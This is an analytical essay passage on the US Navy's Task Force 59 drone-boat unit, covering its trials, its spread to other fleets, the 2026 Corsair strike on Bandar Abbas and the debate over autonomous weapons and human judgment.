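The task force itself tried to move craft from trials into regular operations by commissioning Task Group 59.1 on 3 January 2024. Lieutenant Luis Echeverria, the group's commander, said it would operate craft that the task force had already tested and found sustainable. In Breaking Defense's *Commander* (2024), he listed the Devil Ray, the smaller T-12, the Arabian Fox from L3Harris, the Lightfish from Seasats and the Triton.

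The group started with seven sailors and some civilian contractors, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). DefenseScoop's *Task Force 59* reports that the whole task force earlier had only 21 sailors, many of them part-time. A unit of that size could run trials and short deployments but could hardly maintain a permanent patrol.

It also began work during the Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping, the largest naval fight in the region for years. Chernitzer, the Fifth Fleet's spokesman, told Stars and Stripes that Task Force 59 was not involved in defending ships there or in operations against Houthi positions in Yemen. Small surveillance boats cannot shoot down missiles, so their absence from convoy defence is unsurprising. Still, more than two years after its founding, the task force had no part in the fighting in its own waters, unless its drones helped to intercept smuggled weapons. Cooper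 would not rule that out when reporters asked about a seizure of Iranian-made missile parts that month.

The group's first task was to send a Lightfish into the Red Sea with untested deception equipment. "We failed", Echeverria told an audience in 2025. Later in 2024 an improved Lightfish worked with crewed ships on a 17-day voyage, covering 600 nautical miles at an average of about 1.5 knots. In the spring of 2025 the group sent out boats that could find their position when an enemy was jamming GPS. Seck thought they were most likely Saildrone Voyagers, but also put their length at under 14 feet, which is much shorter than even Saildrone's 23-foot Explorer.

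According to Seck, the group was meant partly to stop the Navy from investing in technology that was not ready. By that standard, rejecting a boat is a useful result, and a count of the craft that survived understates the value of the trials. But the Navy has not published a list of the craft it rejected or the purchases it avoided.

The armed trials also continued. In late 2023 a Devil Ray fired Switchblade missiles at a target boat in the Gulf on the command of a sailor in Bahrain, and NAVCENT said that the munitions in that series of exercises "hit every time". NAVCENT's *Task Group 59.1 Conducts Digital Talon 3.0* (2024) reports that on 5 November 2024 the task group remotely launched a loitering munition, a drone that can circle before it dives onto a target. In August 2025 NAVCENT credited the task force with the first remote launch of such a weapon from an unmanned system. That claim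 is puzzling because the Switchblades fired in 2023 were also loitering munitions. The 2024 launch may have been new because the exercise tested communications over the horizon. This work clearly grew out of the unit's own trials, but it is unclear whether the Navy bought any armed boats as a result.

The Flexrotor, a small surveillance drone, may be the best example of a trial that lasted. By August 2025 it had flown for more than 600 hours from six Navy ships, averaging over six hours a flight. To get it aboard, the task force had won approval from the Pentagon and from the Navy commands responsible for aircraft and ships. Those approvals are slow to get, and they should be useful to other crews even if the unit in Bahrain closes.

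### Craft from elsewhere

Most of the newer systems came to the task force from outside. On 16 December 2025 the littoral combat ship USS Santa Barbara launched a Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) in the Gulf, the Navy's first launch of a one-way attack drone from a ship at sea. The LUCAS costs about $35,000, and American engineers copied it from Iran's Shahed-136, according to Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025).

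Task Force 59 launched the LUCAS drone, but the drone belonged to another unit, Task Force Scorpion Strike, according to Naval Aviation News in *Navy in Middle East Launches Attack Drone at Sea for First Time* (2026). The special operations command for the Middle East started Scorpion Strike, and CENTCOM announced it four months after the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to buy cheap drones faster. So the LUCAS did not come out of the Bahrain trials. Task Force 59 contributed people who knew how to work with drones aboard ships, and the Flexrotor flights had probably given them useful practice.

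The GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft) has an even weaker connection to the trials. On 26 March 2026 CENTCOM acknowledged using these 16-foot motor boats for patrols in the war with Iran. The Maryland company BlackSea builds them, and in earlier testing one hit another vessel at high speed off California, according to SOFX. In SOFX's account of the acknowledgement, CENTCOM did not identify Task Force 59 as the operator. BlackSea kept a support team in Bahrain, which suggests that the boats at least used the same base as the task force.

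By then, the boats had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles. The war was 26 days old, or 624 hours, so on average less than one GARC was at sea at any time. That is a modest start, although the GARC entered a war before far more expensive Navy programs did.

The same day, the Navy cancelled one of those programs, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, a plan for medium-sized uncrewed vessels that it had introduced only in July 2025. Rebecca Gassler, the executive in charge of robotic purchases, said the replacement would skip prototypes and test production-ready vessels on the water. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* that the Navy ordered 30 medium vessels that September. Task Force 59 had also looked for finished boats on the market since 2021, but the new vessels are much larger, and impatience with slow programs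 could have led the Navy to the same method without the task force's influence.

The Corsair, which Task Force 59 has operated since late March, is the new boat most closely tied to the unit. It was not among the craft Echeverria listed in 2024, and it arrived while the Pentagon was sending drones to the region in bulk. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) carries an announcement from a separate Pentagon purchasing office, which said it had delivered more than 100 surface and underwater craft to CENTCOM that year. These were part of a $782 million investment that also bought attack drones and defences against drones. The office did not name the models, so the Corsairs may not be among them.

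That one office therefore supplied more craft in a year than Cooper's old target had called for, though not all of them are necessarily on patrol. It had far more money than the task force ever did. Wartime demand and Hegseth's orders explain the surge more directly than the early trials do.

The rescue in June 2026 is the best evidence that the unit itself had lasting value. An Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman, and a Corsair found the two crew members in the water. They climbed aboard, and the boat took them to where a helicopter could hoist them up. The rescue took about two hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. The boat had been with the task force for less than three months, but the task force had spent nearly five years operating drones alongside crewed ships and aircraft. That experience presumably helped, but it is impossible to say how much, since a newer unit with the same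 boat might have managed the rescue too.

Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the Navy, told Oliverio (2026) in *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* that the war gives the Navy an "unrivaled opportunity" to work out how to command, deploy and maintain robotic craft. An unnamed US official told Oliverio that the systems had been effective, especially in reducing the risk to American personnel, but gave no figures.

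### The older boats and the Bahrain base

At least two boats from the early trials are still in use. ABC named the Saildrone and the Devil Ray among the task force's craft in June 2026, and CENTCOM was still defending Saildrones in September. The T-12, Arabian Fox and Triton are harder to trace after Echeverria's January 2024 list, as is the Lightfish after its voyage later that year. They may have gone back to their makers, or the Navy may have stopped mentioning them.

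The unit's current location is also uncertain. In September the IRGC claimed that a unit in Khasab now ran the Saildrones and that Iranian strikes had targeted the US naval base in Bahrain, according to Xinhua. The United States has not confirmed a move. Khasab lies beside the Strait of Hormuz, so the Navy would have good reason to launch boats there even if Bahrain were undamaged. The task force had also spread out long before the war, opening a second hub at Aqaba, Jordan, within its first eight months. In June Hawkins still described it as part of the Fifth Fleet, so its headquarters may have stayed where it was while some boats moved.

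### Imitation by other fleets

Gilday wanted to copy the task force almost as soon as it was fully operational. In January 2023 he said he would move faster to spread its work beyond the Fifth Fleet, according to Defense One's *As a Groundbreaking Unmanned Task Force Hits Stride, Navy Mulls the Next*. In April he and Del Toro chose the Fourth Fleet, which covers the waters around Central and South America, for this expansion. Defense Daily's *Fourth Fleet Means To 'Operationalize' Unmanned Systems For Months At A Time* reported that the fleet's commander meant to use drones in real operations as well as exercises.

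The Fourth Fleet most clearly inherited the task force's work. Echeverria told Seck that his group had sent boats tested in the Middle East to the fleet for use in operations. Early in 2025 the fleet announced Operation Southern Spear, which was to use long-endurance robotic boats and small fast interceptors against drug traffickers, the same combination that Cooper had planned for the Gulf. Clark would have preferred the Navy to go straight to the Pacific, where conditions and missions are different. Tracking smugglers off South America is similar to the job the boats already did around Arabia, so success there would not resolve his concern.

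The Navy's command for Europe and Africa set up its own robotics unit, Task Force 66. In spring 2025, a multinational naval task force under Australian command used uncrewed vessels in the Red Sea to look for smugglers and decide where to send warships (Combined Maritime Forces, 2025). Clark had hoped such coalitions would take over surveillance and leave the US Navy to develop drones for combat.

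Not every uncrewed vessel in the fleet came from Task Force 59's work in Bahrain. In October 2026 the Navy sent an uncrewed vessel, the Seahawk, to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). The Seahawk is much larger than the task force's vessels and came from a separate line of Navy research.

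Cooper, who now heads CENTCOM, has returned to the idea of a shared fleet. In August 2026 he announced Task Force Falcon Strike, in which the United States and its regional partners would operate attack drones in the air, on the surface and under water. Seapower's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026) reports that special operations staff, not Task Force 59, will lead it. At the time, CENTCOM had only begun to consult its partners and invite them to join.

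## What does its record show about autonomy in naval warfare?

People call a drone boat autonomous for at least three reasons: it steers itself, its software picks out suspicious ships, or it chooses what to attack. A boat can do one of these without the others. A Saildrone, for example, can hold its course for weeks while people ashore judge what its cameras see. A July 2026 Just Security analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse weapons that need an operator with weapons that don't.

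### Navigation, detection and target selection

There is good evidence that Task Force 59's boats can steer themselves. Saildrones have spent months at sea, and the Corsair that rescued the Apache crew navigated to them on its own. Saronic also ran eight Corsairs beyond their operators' line of sight for a week, according to WorkBoat's *US built USV strikes Iran in first combat use* (2026). They made nonstop trips of more than 92 hours and a five-day loiter in waves of over five feet. In another company demonstration, which Janes described, staff marked out an area of sea and a Corsair's software searched it using the boat's own sensors.

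The task force has also used software to help its operators. According to Naval News, Cooper described a "single pane of glass" in January 2023, a control system in which AI helped one person run several craft at once. There is less evidence of software that reliably picks out suspicious ships, which Corridan was still working towards that October. In Kurilla's example of the dhow, the software only prompted a closer look, and people ashore decided what to do next.

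Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. No public evidence shows that Task Force 59 has used one.

In Task Force 59's live-fire trials in late 2023, a sailor in Bahrain gave the command to fire at a training target, and a T-38 Devil Ray in the Gulf launched Switchblades. NAVCENT did not explain in its announcement whether a person or the munition's software controlled the final dive. The Switchblades were possibly the 300 model, which can fly for up to 20 minutes, according to Forces News' *US deploys sea drones to attack an Iranian naval base*. That could be long enough for an operator to look again and call off an attack, provided the link holds.

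NAVCENT said the munitions hit every time but did not give the number of shots, so the claim is hard to evaluate. A weapon that hits half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of hitting on all of three shots.

### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

The Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on these weapons, in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Pentagon's summary.

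That is looser than requiring a person to approve every shot. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. A statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The rule's wording does not guarantee this, because an appropriate level of judgment could mean approving a mission hours before the weapon reaches its target.

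The rule may also have changed. In a memorandum dated 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The 2023 rule was probably still in force on 12 July, when American forces first used drone boats as weapons in combat.

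### The strike on Bandar Abbas

That day three Corsairs packed with explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) called this the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. The boats were a small part of a larger attack. Schogol's *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a ceasefire had just collapsed and that US forces had hit more than 300 targets in about a week.

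Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026) describes a 24-second video released by CENTCOM. Three boats approach the shore separately, two of them apparently heading for the same dock. The video then cuts to a camera on the bow of one boat as it closes on a dock holding a small submarine, and ends with three explosions seen from above. The Aviationist (2026) reported that observers had identified the submarine as a Ghadir-class midget, a 115-ton type built for shallow water. An X user matched the footage to a position inside the base, which showed that the boats had got deep into the harbour before exploding.

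The video and the geolocation together make it hard to doubt that drone boats reached the base and exploded there. They do not show how much damage the boats did, because the video stops right after the explosions. Sandboxx's *Firm behind Navy drone which took out an Iranian sub* claims in its title that the drone destroyed the submarine, which goes further than the footage or CENTCOM's statement. CENTCOM gave the number of boats that hit the port but not the number it launched, so the success rate cannot be calculated.

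Only CENTCOM's own statement supports its claim that the strikes "degraded Iran's ability to continue attacking commercial shipping." The claim may be true of the strikes as a whole. The boats' contribution is doubtful, because their target, a submarine on a maintenance gantry, posed no immediate threat to tankers.

Reports also conflict on who ran the operation. Forces News said Task Force 59 operated the boats, and Barrett presented the strike as an expansion of the unit's surveillance mission. But The Aviationist relayed a report from USNI News, a naval news service, in which a US defense official said CENTCOM had run the operation directly, without Task Force 59 or the Navy. The official's account is more specific and probably right. If so, the strike is evidence about a boat the task force uses but isn't part of the task force's own combat record.

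The public does not know who or what steered the boats in the last few hundred metres. An operator could have guided each one by video, or each boat could have followed a programmed route to fixed coordinates or used software to recognise the dock from its camera. The Aviationist wrote that the three boats approached "independently", which describes their separate paths and does not show that they steered themselves. The footage from the bow must have been sent over a live link, because the boat destroyed itself. Somebody could therefore have been watching, and might have been able to intervene.

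The target did not require much autonomy either, because a dock does not move and commanders could have chosen it from earlier surveillance. If they did, a Corsair that steered itself all the way in would have worked much like a cruise missile, navigating to a target that people had picked. It would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon only if its software had chosen what to hit, for instance by searching the waterfront for any submarine, and no public evidence suggests that it did.

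### The case for small drone boats

Supporters say drone boats give a navy short of ships more reach for less money and keep sailors out of danger. Carlos Del Toro, then the Navy secretary, made both arguments when he praised Task Force 59 in 2023. He wanted a mixed fleet that would cut operating costs and reduce risk to personnel in places such as the South China Sea. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses sees the war as a chance to learn how to command and maintain such craft at scale.

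More recent official statements concern more than the task force. Vice Admiral Elizabeth Okano, a senior Navy acquisition officer, told a conference in February 2026 that "autonomy is changing the character of warfare", citing Ukraine and the Red Sea. *US forces use USVs for first combat operations* (Fabey, 2026) reports her remarks alongside the Navy's shipbuilding plan from May, which presents small USVs as useful for allies who need to patrol their own coasts but cannot afford "exquisite ships". Cooper wanted something similar from his partners in the Gulf.

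The war supports the argument that drones keep people out of danger better than it supports the argument about cost. The Corsair rescue took two people out of waters within reach of Iranian fire. In *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026), Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, says that underwater drones also cleared mines around the strait. That work would otherwise put people close to explosives. In *Marine Colonel Who Led Mideast Combat Deployment Wants His Own Drone Boats* (Altman, 2026), the colonel likewise argues that the first thing through a breach should be a robot. The strike on the dock at Bandar Abbas is weaker evidence, because the United States could have used a missile, which also has no crew.

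The advantage of having many boats depends on how many a factory can build, and published figures for the Corsair differ by a factor of ten. AGSI counts 30 by May 2026, while Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) cites a company post for a total of at least 300 by the same month. Thirty boats could support occasional raids, but the Navy would soon run out if it used up three at a time.

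### Iran's unmanned boats

Cheap uncrewed boats suit Iran for the same reasons. On 29 November 2026, CENTCOM struck what it described as an unmanned IRGC boat trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses told Newsweek (*Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*, 2026) that Iran can afford more of these craft than crewed vessels and can use them against merchant ships, which have little protection. The United States also has to use far more money and equipment to defend against a drone boat than Iran uses to send one.

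Iran was working on naval drones before Task Force 59 was formed. Researchers at a Tehran university unveiled a small prototype in 2012 that could carry only four kilograms, and by 2023 Iran was displaying several underwater vehicles. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, have used explosive boats for years. In 2017 one of these boats hit a Saudi frigate and killed two of its crew, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026). Captured American drones could still speed up Iran's work. Eric Lob of Florida International University pointed out that Iran had copied or modified aerial drones it brought down. The captured Dive-LD gives Iran's engineers an underwater vehicle to study.

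These boats also complicate the task force's aim of deterrence. In September, The Maritime Executive called the drone capability Task Force 59 had developed "clearly a powerful tool" and judged that the drones probably discouraged small Iranian craft from putting to sea and helped to stop them laying mines. That may have been right about crewed boats at the time, since Iranian sailors may stay in port when an American drone is watching. But a commander who sends an uncrewed boat risks only the boat. The November strike suggests that the Americans could find and destroy at least one such craft, but Iran had still been willing to send it.

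### From the Gulf to the Pacific

Del Toro promised in 2023 to apply the task force's lessons in the Pacific. But Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute expected the Pacific Fleet to want drones mainly for attack. If so, the lessons from the Gulf are of limited use, because photographing traffic with a few boats does not show how well a fleet of them could find and hit Chinese warships.

Distance is a bigger problem for small boats in the western Pacific than in the Gulf. A Corsair can travel a little over 1,000 nautical miles. Bahrain is only about 300 from Bandar Abbas, but Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is about 1,500 from Taiwan, so a Corsair could not get there without refuelling. It could reach Taiwan from Okinawa or the northern Philippines, or from a ship that carried it most of the way. Small boats could still be useful there, but the Navy would need bases or ships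 within range of Chinese missiles.

Uncrewed boats can probably survive bad weather better than critics might expect. A Saildrone has already sailed around Antarctica, and Saronic reported no loss of performance in its week-long Corsair trial. But the trial's five-foot waves were far smaller than those a Pacific storm can produce, and keeping a camera or weapon trained on a moving ship in rough water is harder than staying afloat.

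Jamming is the problem most directly relevant to autonomy. The Corsair in the Janes demonstration carried more than one satellite link, so its operator could switch if one failed, but a strong opponent would try to cut them all. The IRGC claimed to have done something similar to a Corsair in December. A boat that lost contact could continue toward a dock using the coordinates it already had, but to attack a moving warship it would have to find the ship again, tell it apart from other vessels and decide whether to attack. The Navy would have to choose between a weapon that aborts its attack and one that selects its own target. Task Force 59's public record offers little help with that choice, because in its best-documented trial a person could still send the order to fire.

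The fourth difference is the strength of the opponent. American aircraft had been destroying radars and air defences around Bandar Abbas for some time before the Corsairs arrived. The Maritime Executive inferred from the daylight attack that the base had become safe enough for testing a new weapon. Forces News judged that Iran could easily have defended the boats' route if it had prepared. China's defences would be intact at the start of a war, and it has had years to study such attacks.

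Ukraine provides the best evidence that drone boats can work against a stronger enemy. Its explosive boats helped drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from occupied Crimea, although Ukraine had almost no crewed navy. Russia responded by investing in defences against them, so early successes may be hard to repeat. Because the Black Sea is enclosed and Ukraine launches from its own coast, its campaign is a better guide to fighting near Taiwan's shores than to crossing the open Pacific.

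### The move to larger vessels

The Navy is now trying bigger uncrewed ships, which could solve part of the distance problem. In October 2026 Cao announced that the carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had become the first carrier group to deploy with a medium-sized unmanned vessel. Navy spokespeople would not tell Vincent which vessel it was, but Leidos had already confirmed that its Seahawk was operating with the group. The deployment came sooner than Admiral Gilday expected in 2023, when he predicted one "probably by 2027" and thought the first such vessels would still carry some people.

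The Seahawk displaces 145 long tons and can hold 14,000 gallons of fuel. According to Naval Today, it can follow collision rules, avoid areas its operators have marked as off limits and keep to a route without GPS. The strike group was bound for the Middle East, but its carrier, which left San Diego in late September, stopped at Yokosuka, Japan, on 16 October. If the Seahawk kept up with the carrier, it crossed nearly 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. That would be a much better test of its range and ability to handle weather than anything Task Force 59 has done in the Gulf, but it would provide little evidence of how the vessel would cope with jamming or an enemy trying to sink it.

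Larger vessels are more expensive. According to Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, the 30 medium vessels that the Navy ordered in September cost about $40 million each, or roughly $1.2 billion in all. At the IRGC's valuation of $1.5 million for a Corsair, one medium vessel costs as much as 26 of the small boats. The Navy could lose a few medium vessels without losing any sailors, but it could hardly treat vessels this expensive as disposable.

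Seck (2026) noted in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* that key questions remained about how the Navy would use its uncrewed craft. Cao's answer was to "imagine having more guns out there". The Seahawk can switch to another communications path if its main link fails, which would help a remote officer keep control of those guns. If every path failed, an armed vessel would have to hold its fire or act on earlier orders.
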